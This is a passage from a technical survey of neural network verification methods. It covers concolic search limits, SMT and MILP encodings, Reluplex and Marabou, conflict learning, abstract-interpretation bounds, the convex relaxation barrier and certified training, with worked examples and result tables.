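A concolic search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist. For one of the 25 classifiers, PyCT went through all 1,500 starting points and made 15,000 queries without finding any discrimination, but Fairify found a counterexample. Searching longer can also find more failures. PyCT changed the two-layer transformer's label on 54 images with a limit of 900 seconds and on 60 with a limit of 1,800 seconds. The solver can also run out of time on a single query. *Hybrid Concolic Testing with Large Language Models for Guided Path Exploration*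 (2026) points out that the tester then has to abandon that path and may miss a bug.

The underlying problem is the number of paths. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so it has up to 2^300 (about 10^90) activation patterns. Each run follows one pattern and can add up to 300 queries to the queue. PyFair uses two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs and squares the maximum number of patterns.

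If a search covers every path and the constraints describe the network exactly, finding no counterexample proves the property, as in the case-by-case proof that f ≤ 2.5 on the example network. The transformer tester cannot give such a proof even if its queue is empty, because replacing the exponentials makes its constraints inexact.

Huang and colleagues used PyFair to try to prove the fairness of five networks that they had made fair by setting every weight on the protected attribute to zero. Within the 1,800-second limit, it proved two of them fair, one after 40 seconds and the other after 1,798. It ran out of time on the other three, completing only three queries on one of them.

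## Deciding a property exactly with SMT and integer programming

A concolic tester solves one activation pattern at a time and usually stops long before it has tried them all, but a proof has to cover every pattern. The example network has only four patterns, and a linear program finds the largest value of f for each.

| Pattern | f | Largest f | Reached at |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, on | 2·x1 | 2 | (1, 0) |
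| on, off | x1 + x2 | 2 | (1, 1) |
| off, on | x1 − x2 | 2 | (1, −1) |
| off, off | 0 | 0 | everywhere in the pattern |

No pattern gives f a value above 2, so the query "f > 2.5" has no solution, which proves that f ≤ 2.5. The query "f > 1.5" has solutions, such as (0.8, 0).

An ACAS Xu network has up to 2^300 activation patterns, far too many to check one by one. SMT solving and mixed-integer programming give the same answer as checking every pattern, but can rule out many patterns in one step. The number they rule out varies greatly between queries. The problem is NP-complete, and all known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

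### A search joined to an arithmetic solver

An SMT solver combines two programs. The first, a SAT solver, handles only yes/no variables. Its input is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of several statements to be true. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, describe the standard search, which dates from the early 1960s:

1. Pick an undecided variable and give it a value.
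2. Work out what follows. If "a or b" must hold and a is false, then b must be true.
3. If this leads to a contradiction, go back to an earlier decision and change it.
4. Stop when every variable has a value, or when no decisions remain to change.

The second program, the theory solver, checks the arithmetic. Suppose p stands for "x > 3" and q for "x < 2". The SAT solver may set both to true, since it treats them as unrelated variables. The theory solver then finds that no x satisfies both and reports a conflict, and the SAT solver tries another combination. This method is called DPLL(T), where T stands for the theory.

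For a ReLU network, each yes/no variable records whether a neuron is on, and the theory is linear arithmetic over the real numbers. This shortens the search because the theory solver can reject a choice of values when only some of the variables have been set. If no input in the region turns on both neuron 3 and neuron 8 of an ACAS Xu network, the search can skip all 2^298 patterns in which both are on.

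### Two ways to encode a network

Write z for a neuron's weighted sum and y for its output. The example network then becomes three equations and two choices:

z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2, f = y1 + y2

for each neuron, either (z ≥ 0 and y = z) or (z ≤ 0 and y = 0)

The negated property and the limits on x1 and x2 complete the query. A larger network needs more equations and one either/or choice for each ReLU.

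A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. It replaces each either/or choice with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If z always lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode the ReLU as:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a), a = 0 or 1

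When a is 1, the second and fourth constraints give y = z. When a is 0, the first and third give y = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. The remaining constraints have no effect. If z can never be negative, or never positive, the neuron is stable and the solver doesn't need to choose a value for a.

The numbers l and u are called big-M constants, because a simpler version uses one large number M for every neuron. Any valid constants give the right answer, but tight ones make the solver faster. A MILP solver starts by letting each a take any value from 0 to 1, which leaves a linear program whose maximum is an upper limit on f. In the example network, l = −2 and u = 2 give a limit of 3, while M = 1000 gives a limit of 1,001.

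Since 3 is still above 2.5, the solver has to split on the first neuron. When that neuron is off, the limit falls to 2, which settles two patterns at once. When it is on, the limit is still 3, so the solver also splits on the second neuron and gets a limit of 2 in both cases. In total, the solver settles three cases instead of four.

*Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) identifies a weakness of big-M constraints: they depend on the sum z but not on the inputs that produce it. In the example network, x1 is at most 1, so y1 ≤ 1 + x2 and y2 ≤ 1 − x2 everywhere on the square. Adding these two constraints gives f ≤ 2 without any split. Such constraints make the program larger, though, and *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) notes that the smaller big-M version can still be faster overall.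 The paper offers a range of encodings between the two.

Tjeng and colleagues measured how much good bounds matter on a digit classifier, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. Their full method first computes rough bounds, then refines them only for neurons that might still be unstable.

| Version | Mean time per image (s) | Mean cases explored |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.52 | 1.91 |
| Slow, tight bounds from the start | 7.77 | 1.91 |
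| Bounds for all possible images, not just the region | 57.96 | 649.63 |

For one digit classifier, Tjeng and colleagues found a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images at this radius and proved robustness for all the others, so the figure is exact. Earlier studies could only give a range. In the full method, at least half of the images needed no search. The last row leaves out an hour of preparation that the solver needs only once. This classifier was trained to be robust, so an ordinary one might take longer to verify.

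### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Reluplex, a solver that Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, extends simplex, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to work on ReLUs directly. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable and a set of equations, the tableau, that expresses some variables (the basic ones) in terms of the others. It can change any non-basic variable and recalculate the basic ones, so the equations always hold, but some values may be outside their limits. To correct a basic variable, simplex rearranges an equation to swap it with a non-basic one (a pivot), then sets it directly.

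Reluplex also allows y to differ from ReLU(z) for a while. Its main loop is:

1. If a variable is outside its limits, correct it as simplex does. If no other variable has room to move, this case has no solution.
2. If all the limits hold but some y differs from ReLU(z), change y or z to repair it. This may push other variables outside their limits, so return to step 1.
3. If the same ReLU has needed five repairs, split the problem into one case with z ≥ 0 and another with z ≤ 0.
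4. If every limit and every ReLU holds, report the solution. If every case has failed, report that there is none.

The table shows a possible run on the example network. This form of simplex needs ≥ instead of >, so the query is f ≥ 1.6. Any solution also satisfies f > 1.5.

| Step | x1 | x2 | z1 | y1 | z2 | y2 | f | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | f is too small |
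| Raise f, using y1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | y1 is not ReLU(z1) |
| Raise z1 to match, using x2 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | −1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | x2 is above 1 |
| Lower x2 to 1, using x1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 0 | 1.6 | nothing |

Reluplex finds the counterexample (0.6, 1) with one repair and no splits. The query "f > 2.5" has no solution, so repairs alone can't resolve it and Reluplex may have to split into cases. When both neurons are on, for example, f equals 2·x1. Since x1 is at most 1, f can't exceed 2, so this case has no solution.

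Reluplex also uses the tableau to narrow the limits on each variable as it runs. If the lower limit of a neuron's sum rises above zero, the neuron must be on and needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that they often needed to split on only about 10% of the ReLUs.

### Results on ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple, satisfiable queries about two ACAS Xu networks. With a four-hour limit, two SMT solvers solved none of the eight and two others solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver, solved three within a second each and ran out of time on every query that needed splitting. Reluplex solved all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds each.

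The comparison with Gurobi is weak evidence about integer programming in general, because Katz and colleagues encoded the ReLUs with a very large M. Tjeng and colleagues' MILP verifier used computed bounds instead, and was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex at finding the smallest input change that alters a digit classifier's answer.

The next table gives Reluplex's results for seven of the ten ACAS Xu properties. The times are totals over the networks that it finished.

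| Property | Result | Hours | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: intruder distant and slow, "clear of conflict" score at most 1,500 | proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 | 1,522,384 |
| 2: same encounter, "clear of conflict" never scores highest | proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 | 372,903 |
| 3: intruder straight ahead and approaching, never "clear of conflict" | proved for 42 | 7.8 | 52,080 |
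| 4: intruder straight ahead and moving away more slowly, never "clear of conflict" | proved for 42 | 3.5 | 23,940 |
| 6: intruder far away, always "clear of conflict" | proved for 1 | 50 | 548,496 |
| 7: large vertical separation, never a strong turn | timed out on 1 | – | – |
| 8: large vertical separation after "weak left", only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | violated by 1 | 11 | 116,697 |

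Checking property 1 was slow, taking an average of 2.7 hours and about 37,000 splits per network, but this is far fewer splits than the 2^300 possible patterns. The 35 violations of property 2 were acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may favor a turn even when the intruder is far away, which the property did not allow for.

Proving local robustness took much longer for larger regions. For one input, it took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025 and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) at 0.1.

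These times are now out of date. In Duong and colleagues' 2023 tests, the tool nnenum, which computes the sets of values that neurons can reach, settled all 186 standard ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 15 minutes per query.

### Marabou

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that a procedure called DeepSoI has since replaced the original repair loop. DeepSoI adds up how far the current values are from satisfying each ReLU and tries to reduce this total to zero. If it gets stuck, Marabou splits on the ReLU that seems to affect the total most, and it recomputes bounds on the neurons after every split. Marabou can also pass the whole query to Gurobi instead of using its own search, since each approach is faster on some problems.

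Version 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 of 745 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Typical peak memory use fell from 604 to 57 megabytes.

An exact search can find failures that other methods miss. Researchers used Marabou to check whether a robot's navigation network could trap it in an endless loop. They chained several copies of the network and required the last state to equal the first. Marabou found loops in cases where gradient-based searches found none, and the researchers later observed such loops in the real world. Another study used Marabou to check Decima, a network that schedules computing jobs, for whether users could get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. They could not for the vast majority of the job profiles tested, but Marabou found exceptions.

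### Learning from conflicts

A simple case-by-case search can fail for the same reason many times in different branches. Conflict learning avoids this by turning each failed combination of neuron states into a clause that rules out that combination for the rest of the search. Albarghouthi calls conflict learning a key idea in modern SAT and SMT solvers. Duong and colleagues built it into NeuralSAT, a neural network verifier.

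In the example network, suppose the query is "f > 2.5" and the search first turns the first neuron off. Then f is at most 2 whether the second neuron is on or off, so NeuralSAT would record the clause "the first neuron is on". Turning the second neuron off fails in the same way and gives the clause "the second neuron is on". The only remaining pattern has both neurons on, and it also fails.

Clauses are more useful in a longer search. Duong and colleagues give an example with these four clauses:

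- if neuron 1 is on, neuron 2 is on;
- if neuron 1 is on and neuron 5 is off, neuron 3 is on;
- if neuron 2 is on, neuron 4 is on;
- neurons 3 and 4 are not both on.

Suppose the third decision in the search turns neuron 5 off and the sixth turns neuron 1 on. Neurons 2, 3 and 4 must then all be on, which violates the last clause. NeuralSAT traces this contradiction to the third and sixth decisions, not the fourth or fifth, and adds the clause "neuron 1 is off or neuron 5 is on". It then returns directly to the third decision and turns neuron 1 off. Whenever neuron 5 is off later in the search, the new clause immediately forces neuron 1 off.

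In a network of n neurons, a clause about c of them rules out 2^(n−c) patterns. In the largest network that Duong and colleagues tested, with 62,464 neurons, the average clause involved 16 neurons, so it ruled out 2^62,448 patterns. That is only one in 65,536 of all patterns, and many of those ruled out may not occur for any input.

NeuralSAT sometimes restarts the search with a different order of decisions but keeps the clauses it has learned. On 60 hard queries about image classifiers, it solved 58 with restarts and 38 without. Both versions used conflict learning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of learning. α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with case splits, solved all 60. NeuralSAT also did worse than the 2021 version of Marabou on the small ACAS Xu networks, where splitting the five-dimensional input region works well. Kaulen and colleagues report that NeuralSAT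 came second to α,β-CROWN in the 2025 competition.

### Reusing conflicts in related queries

Engineers often run many similar queries on one network. For instance, they may run a verifier at one radius after another to find the largest at which an image keeps its label. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) extends Marabou to reuse the conflicts from earlier queries.

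A conflict carries over safely to a new query if the new input region and set of forbidden outputs both lie within the old ones. In the example network, turning the first neuron off rules out f > 2.5 on the square, and therefore on any smaller square inside it. The clause would be wrong on a square from −2 to 2, because the input (2, −2) turns the first neuron off and gives f = 4. A search for the largest safe radius can therefore reuse conflicts only from larger radii.

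Elsaleh and colleagues tried this on two tasks where they could measure the time saved:

| Task | Mean time without reuse (s) | Mean time with reuse (s) | Speedup | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest safe radius for 1,000 digit images | 315.6 | 233.5 | 1.35× | 160 → 185 |
| Splitting the input region, 491 queries about a spacecraft docking controller | 84.1 | 43.9 | 1.92× | 489 → 491 |

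The docking figures leave out 189 easier queries that needed no splitting, so the saving across all the docking queries would be smaller. Most of the digit images remained unsolved even with reuse.

A third task was to find a small set of pixels that by itself guarantees a traffic-sign classifier's answer. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts that later queries could reuse. For those 70, the average set shrank negligibly, from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels, although the search tended to reach small sets sooner.

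### What the verdict guarantees

A verdict of "proved" can be trusted only if the solver is sound. Katz and colleagues prove that Reluplex is sound by showing that none of its steps loses a solution. Pivots don't change which values satisfy the equations, and after a split every solution belongs to at least one of the two cases. If a counterexample existed, at least one case would contain it, so Reluplex could not rule out every case. Reluplex is also complete if it limits the number of repairs, because there are finitely many ReLUs to split on, and after the last split each case is a linear program, which simplex can decide.

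These proofs apply to the algorithm run with exact arithmetic. The 2017 program rounded numbers to save time, so Katz and colleagues do not claim that its verdicts are guaranteed. Tjeng and colleagues point out that even a complete verifier with a time limit leaves some queries undecided.

### Networks that the encoding can describe exactly

An exact encoding needs every operation in the network to be piecewise linear. ReLUs meet this requirement, as do linear operations such as convolutions, average pooling, the shortcut connections in residual networks, and batch normalisation once training is over. Maximum pooling, which outputs the largest of several values, also meets it, but its encoding needs a 0-or-1 variable for each value, with exactly one of them equal to 1. Tjeng and colleagues used such encodings on networks with over 100,000 ReLUs. The region and the condition on the outputs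 must also consist of linear constraints, possibly joined by "and" and "or".

Sigmoid, tanh and softmax are curved, so no finite set of linear pieces describes them exactly. Engineers can ignore a softmax at the end of a classifier and compare the scores directly, because softmax keeps them in the same order. But a transformer also uses softmax inside its attention layers, where the exact attention weights affect the rest of the computation.

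For such functions, Marabou uses a relaxation, a set of linear constraints satisfied by every point on the true curve and some points off it. A proof is still valid, but a counterexample may be false because it uses a point off the curve. Marabou can then add constraints that exclude the false point and try again, but Wu and colleagues had implemented this only for sigmoid and tanh. The process may also never end, because linear constraints can't match a curve exactly and so always allow other false points.

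The 2025 competition included a benchmark of two small image transformers with softmax in their attention layers, each with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. NeuralSAT did not enter this benchmark. The tools that did, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, compute bounds for the softmax instead of encoding it exactly.

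## Bounding the outputs by abstract interpretation

An exact solver may have to settle thousands of cases. Abstract interpretation avoids splitting the problem into cases by computing limits on the outputs in one pass through the network. It starts with a simple shape, such as a box, that contains every input in the region. For each layer, it then computes a new shape that contains everything the layer can output for points in the previous shape. If the last shape lies within the acceptable outputs, every real output is acceptable and the property is proved. If part of the shape lies outside, the result is "unknown", because that part may contain no real outputs.

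Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed the method for ordinary programs in 1977, and the tool AI2 applied it to neural networks in 2018. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) calls a step sound if the new shape contains every value the layer can produce from values in the old one. A chain of sound steps is also sound, so a developer has to prove soundness only once for each type of layer.

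The shape determines how tight the limits are and how much computation they take. The table shows the upper limit for each of five kinds of shape on the example network, whose true maximum is 2.

| Shape | What it records | Upper limit on f |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | the lowest and highest value of each neuron | 4 |
| Zonotopes | how each neuron depends on shared quantities | 3 |
| Linear bounds | a line above and a line below each neuron | 3 |
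| Joint bounds | limits on combinations of neurons | 2 |
| Semidefinite bounds | limits on products of values | 2.41 |

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation represents the intervals at each layer by their midpoints c and radii r. A weighted sum Wx + b turns these into midpoints Wc + b and radii |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU, the method applies the function to both ends of each interval. The calculation takes about as long as running the network twice.

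In the example network, both inputs have midpoint 0 and radius 1, so both sums have midpoint 0 and radius 2. The sums therefore lie between −2 and 2, the ReLU outputs between 0 and 2, and f between 0 and 4. But f could reach 4 only if x2 were 1 for the first neuron and −1 for the second. The upper bound is loose because intervals do not record that both neurons depend on the same x2.

### Lines above and below a ReLU

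Tighter methods keep each neuron's formula. Weighted sums such as z1 = x1 + x2 need no approximation, and a ReLU needs none either if its sum never changes sign in the region. Only unstable neurons, whose sums have lower and upper limits l < 0 < u, need a relaxation.

The graph of ReLU(z) runs from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u) and bends upwards in between, so it never rises above the straight line joining them. That line has slope u/(u − l) and passes through (l, 0), which gives the upper bound:

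ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

If z is negative, the ReLU is 0 and the right-hand side is at least 0. If z is positive, the right-hand side exceeds z by −l(u − z)/(u − l), which is never negative, so the inequality holds in both cases. The gap between the line and the ReLU is widest at z = 0, where it is −ul/(u − l). A neuron with limits −2 and 2 has a gap of 1 there, while one with limits −0.1 and 2 has a gap of less than 0.1.

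ReLU(z) is at least 0 and at least z. These two lower bounds and the upper line form a triangle, the smallest convex shape that contains the graph. A shape is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Faster methods replace the two lower bounds with a single line λz, where λ is between 0 and 1.

If the lower line has the same slope as the upper one, the result is a zonotope. In the example network, l = −2 and u = 2, so each ReLU output lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1. Adding the bounds for the two neurons shows that f lies between x1 and x1 + 2, and therefore between −1 and 3. The lower bound is loose, since a sum of ReLUs can't be negative.

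DeepPoly and CROWN can give the lower line a different slope, usually 0 or 1. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, describe the two methods as mathematically identical. With slope 0 the lower limit on f becomes 0. The upper limit is the same as before:

f ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The bound of 3 is tighter than the interval bound of 4 because the x2 terms cancel, but it is still above 2.5, so "f ≤ 2.5" remains unknown. The relaxation reaches 3 at the input (1, 0), where each neuron's upper bound is 1.5. The network itself outputs 1 + 1 = 2 there, so this input is not a real counterexample.

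In a deeper network, the calculation works backwards from the output. To find an upper limit, it replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its upper line and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. It repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain, then finds the largest value in the region. The procedure also works for sigmoid, tanh and other curved functions, given lines above and below them. α-CROWN also adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to make the final limit as tight as possible.

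### Why the error grows with depth

The lines for a neuron depend on its limits l and u, which come from the approximations in earlier layers. Suppose the example network had another layer containing the neuron ReLU(f − 2.2). Since f never exceeds 2, this neuron is always off. But the linear bounds only show that f ≤ 3, so the neuron's sum appears to range up to 0.8. The analysis therefore treats the neuron as unstable and lets it output up to 0.8 instead of 0. If the next layer multiplies that output by 10, the error grows to 8.

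*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang et al., 2019) identifies this as one of three causes of loose bounds. The second is that every unstable neuron adds its own error. The third is that the limits l and u bound each neuron in a layer independently, although the neurons share inputs. A larger input region also loosens the bounds, because it makes more neurons unstable and widens their limits.

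### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 researchers had published many ways of choosing the lines. Salman and colleagues showed that nearly all of them were versions of one method, which relaxes each activation function separately. For ReLU networks, no version of this method can do better than using the full triangle for every neuron and solving the resulting linear programs exactly. Salman and colleagues computed this best case on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 years of processor time.

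The table shows some of the results for a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained in three ways. The figures are bounds on the share of test images that the network misclassifies, either unchanged or after some change within the radius. The integer-programming solver had at most an hour for each image.

| Training | Radius | Errors actually found | Upper limit, integer programming | Upper limit, best triangles | Upper limit, fast linear bounds |
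|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To be easy to certify | 0.1 | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

The best triangles improve on the fast bounds by about 10 percentage points in the first two rows, but leave most of the gap open. Salman and colleagues also compared the largest radius each method could certify with the smallest at which an attack succeeded. For digit networks trained in the first two ways, the attack radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. They used only ten images per dataset for this comparison because the computation was slow.

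Baader and colleagues prove that building a network differently cannot always remove the barrier. For every network that computes the function max(x1, x2), the triangle is inexact on some box of inputs. One such network computes the function as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the triangle gives an upper limit of 1.5 for this network, while the true maximum is 1.

Intervals have stricter limits. Mirman and colleagues place three points on a line, two units apart, with alternating labels. A network can classify these points correctly and be robust at every radius below 1, but intervals will fail to certify its robustness at some radius below 1. If the network has one hidden layer and there are enough points, intervals can't certify robustness even at a fixed smaller radius. At a radius of 0.5, for example, they can't certify any one-hidden-layer network on nine such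 points.

These theorems concern exact bounds, but close approximations may be enough in practice. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier result that, for any continuous function on a bounded region, some ReLU network approximates it and has interval bounds as close to exact as one likes. So networks that interval analysis handles well exist, but the result doesn't guarantee that training will find them or that they will be small.

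### Joint bounds on several neurons

One way past the barrier is to bound several neurons together. In the example network, |x1 + x2| + |x1 − x2| is twice the larger of |x1| and |x2|, so it is at most 2 on the square. A ReLU's output is never more than the absolute value of its input, so the two outputs add up to at most 2. This joint bound proves "f ≤ 2.5" without any case splits.

Another way is to keep bounding one neuron at a time but include the weighted sum that feeds it, as *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) does. The ReLU output constraints y1 ≤ 1 + x2 and y2 ≤ 1 − x2, which brought the integer program's limit down to 2, are of this kind. The theorem about max(x1, x2) doesn't apply here, because the method's constraints involve each input to the neuron separately.

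Joint bounds take much longer to compute, since the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the group. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) therefore computes them for only a few neurons. Its method, PMNR, starts with DeepPoly's bounds. It scores each unstable neuron by estimating the output's range with the neuron on and off, and picks two or three neurons from the highest-scoring layer. It then bounds combinations of these neurons, such as their sum and difference, uses the results to tighten the other bounds, and repeats this up to ten times.

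Shmuel and Katz added PMNR to Marabou, which goes on to split cases if the first bounds don't settle the query. They compared it with DeepPoly alone and with a version that computes joint bounds for nearly all neurons. The table gives the number of queries solved within a limit of just under four hours. (A leaky ReLU shrinks negative values instead of replacing them with zero.)

| Network | Queries | DeepPoly | PMNR | Joint bounds nearly everywhere |
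|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 8 layers of 100 neurons | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| ReLU with multiplication and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| All six networks | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

PMNR did best overall, but the second row shows that more joint bounds can be worth the time on some networks. DeepPoly was faster on many easy queries, where the extra precision was unnecessary. The test set is also narrow, since all six networks classify handwritten digits and 144 of the queries concern a single image.

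Convex bounds on several neurons jointly can still be loose. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives an example in which the first layer's outputs (u1, u2) can be (2, 0) or (0, 2) but not the point halfway between them, (1, 1). Any convex shape that contains the first two points must also contain the third. The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is at least 1 for every output the first layer can produce but 0 at (1, 1). A method that bounds one layer at a time with convex shapes therefore can't prove a lower limit above 0, however many neurons it considers together.

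Scaling up the last layer's weights can make this error arbitrarily large. Considering several layers together doesn't solve the problem either. For any fixed fraction of the layers short of all of them, Mao and colleagues show how to build a network that defeats the method, and they checked all of their proofs in Lean. A complete verifier therefore has to combine relaxations with another technique, usually splitting the region into cases.

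### Semidefinite bounds and round regions

Semidefinite bounds use products of values. For a ReLU with sum z and output y, the product y(y − z) is always zero, since either y = 0 or y = z. In the example network, adding this equation for the two neurons and rearranging gives:

(f − x1)² + (y1 − y2 − x2)² = x1² + x2² ≤ 2

So f exceeds x1 by at most √2, which means f is at most about 2.41. This proves "f ≤ 2.5". A semidefinite program searches for such arguments automatically by treating each product of two values as a new variable and requiring the table of products to be consistent.

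*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that these programs take too much computation above about 10,000 neurons, whereas linear bound propagation can handle millions. The programs are most useful when the input region is a ball, which limits the straight-line distance from an image instead of the change to each pixel. The corners of the smallest box around a ball in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times as far for a digit image with 784 pixels. A method based on boxes therefore has to cover many inputs that aren't in the region.

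SDP-CROWN (2025) added ellipsoids to linear bound propagation, but their axes had to line up with the neurons. A layer's weights usually tilt an ellipsoid, and an untilted ellipsoid that contains the tilted one can be much larger. Chiu and colleagues' new version keeps the tilted shape. It replaces the condition that takes the most computation with a stricter one that is easier to check, which avoids solving a full semidefinite program at each step. The resulting bound can be looser but is still valid.

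The next table shows the share of test images that each method proved the network classifies correctly throughout the ball. The last column shows the share that survived an attack, which is an upper bound on the share any correct method can prove.

| Network | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | New version | Survived attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary training | 3% | 42% | 69% | 98% |
| Digits, adversarial training | 0% | 33% | 90.5% | 98.5% |
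| Colour photographs, ordinary training | 5% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 75.5% |
| Colour photographs, adversarial training | 0.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 63.5% |

The new version took between 4 and 25 seconds per image, compared with about 8 for SDP-CROWN. The gains were only 2 to 11.5 percentage points on networks whose training had limited how quickly their outputs could change, because SDP-CROWN's ellipsoids already fitted those networks well.

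### Softmax in transformers

Relaxing the softmax in a transformer's attention layers is harder than relaxing a ReLU, because every weight it produces depends on all the scores in the row. Verifiers have usually bounded the softmax first and then worked out the effect on the output. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, instead solve the combined problem exactly. Given limits on each score s_j and a coefficient c_j for its effect on the output, they find the smallest possible value of:

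(sum over j of c_j·exp(s_j)) / (sum over j of exp(s_j))

This is a weighted average of the coefficients. It is smallest when the small coefficients get the highest scores allowed and the large ones get the lowest. To find where to switch from highest to lowest, the method sorts the coefficients and tries all K + 1 possible switch points, where K is the number of scores.

For example, suppose the coefficients are 0, 1 and 5 and every exp(s_j) lies between 1 and 3. Setting exp(s_j) to 3 for none, one, two or all three of the coefficients, starting with the smallest, and to 1 for the rest gives weighted averages of 2, 1.2, 8/7 and 2. The exact minimum is therefore 8/7, or about 1.14.

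This raised the share of correctly classified images certified at a radius of 0.03 from 20.3% to 77.8% on a small transformer that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, with each image cut into 16 patches. With all ten digits and a smaller radius of 0.02, the share rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%. In selected tests on small attention layers, the method took 0.03–0.07 seconds per query, compared with 1.5–3.7 seconds for α-CROWN.

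The result is exact only for the softmax step, and only if the scores can vary independently. In a real transformer, the scores depend on the same input, so the worst combination may never occur. All the models had a single attention block, whereas language models stack dozens, and the error would grow with each block.

### Training a network to have tight bounds

Engineers can make a network easier to analyse by retraining it. The network g(x1, x2) = 2·ReLU(x1), used to check f in the section on differential testing, sets off the alarm on almost the same inputs as f. But interval analysis, the simplest method, gives g an exact upper bound of 2, which proves that g ≤ 2.5. Certified training includes the bound in the training objective to find networks like g.

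Ordinary training reduces the loss on each training image. Adversarial training reduces it on the worst nearby image that an attack can find, which may not be the worst that exists. Certified training uses intervals to compute a lower bound on the right label's score and an upper bound on each wrong label's score, then reduces the loss for that combination of scores. This loss is at least as high as the true worst-case loss. Certified training usually starts with a radius of zero around each image and increases it gradually, because training is unstable otherwise.

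Interval bounds are the loosest, yet training against them has given better results than training against tighter ones. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites two explanations. With tighter relaxations, the loss can jump when the weights change slightly, which makes it hard to minimise. Interval training also pushes the weights towards values that make the intervals nearly exact, which the other methods do not do.

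The price is accuracy on ordinary inputs, and it rises with the radius. Salman and colleagues' small digit classifier misclassified 2.05% of unaltered test images after ordinary training. After an early form of certified training based on linear bounds, it misclassified 4.09% at a radius of 0.1, 15.72% at 0.2 and 39.22% at 0.3. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, Mirman and colleagues reported in 2021 that the best certified accuracy was 60.5%, while the best ordinary networks were over 95% accurate. (Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network provably classifies correctly throughout the region.)

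Newer methods reduce this drawback by combining interval and adversarial training. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses, while SABR computes intervals for a smaller box around an adversarial example. Neither method's loss is a guaranteed upper limit on the worst-case loss, but the final proof is still valid because a sound verifier checks the trained network. Melis and colleagues replace the adversarial loss with one that trains the network to match the outputs of an adversarially trained "teacher" network. This certified up to 5.4 percentage points more images than a rival teacher-based method.

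*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that these methods still generally perform far worse on unaltered images than ordinary training does. Every method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy, but earlier studies compared methods at only one setting each. Kaulen and colleagues searched automatically for each method's best trade-offs and often found better settings than the published ones. Once they had tuned the older methods equally well, much of the progress reported in recent years shrank, especially at larger radii. SABR tended to be better for high ordinary accuracy and MTL-IBP for stronger guarantees.

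Researchers don't know how much of this drawback is unavoidable. Mirman and colleagues argue that the limits of intervals help explain it, but the result about near-exact interval bounds suggests that the training procedure may also contribute. Mao and colleagues propose training against joint bounds. For any piecewise linear function, there is a network that computes it and for which these bounds can be exact. They leave a practical training method to future work.

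## Combining bounds with case splits

Linear bounds could not prove "f ≤ 2.5" on the example network, because they gave an upper limit of 3. Without retraining the network, an engineer can still split the problem into cases and bound each one separately. A case covers fewer inputs or fixes some neurons, so its bounds are usually tighter. This is branch and bound:

1. Compute a bound for the whole problem.
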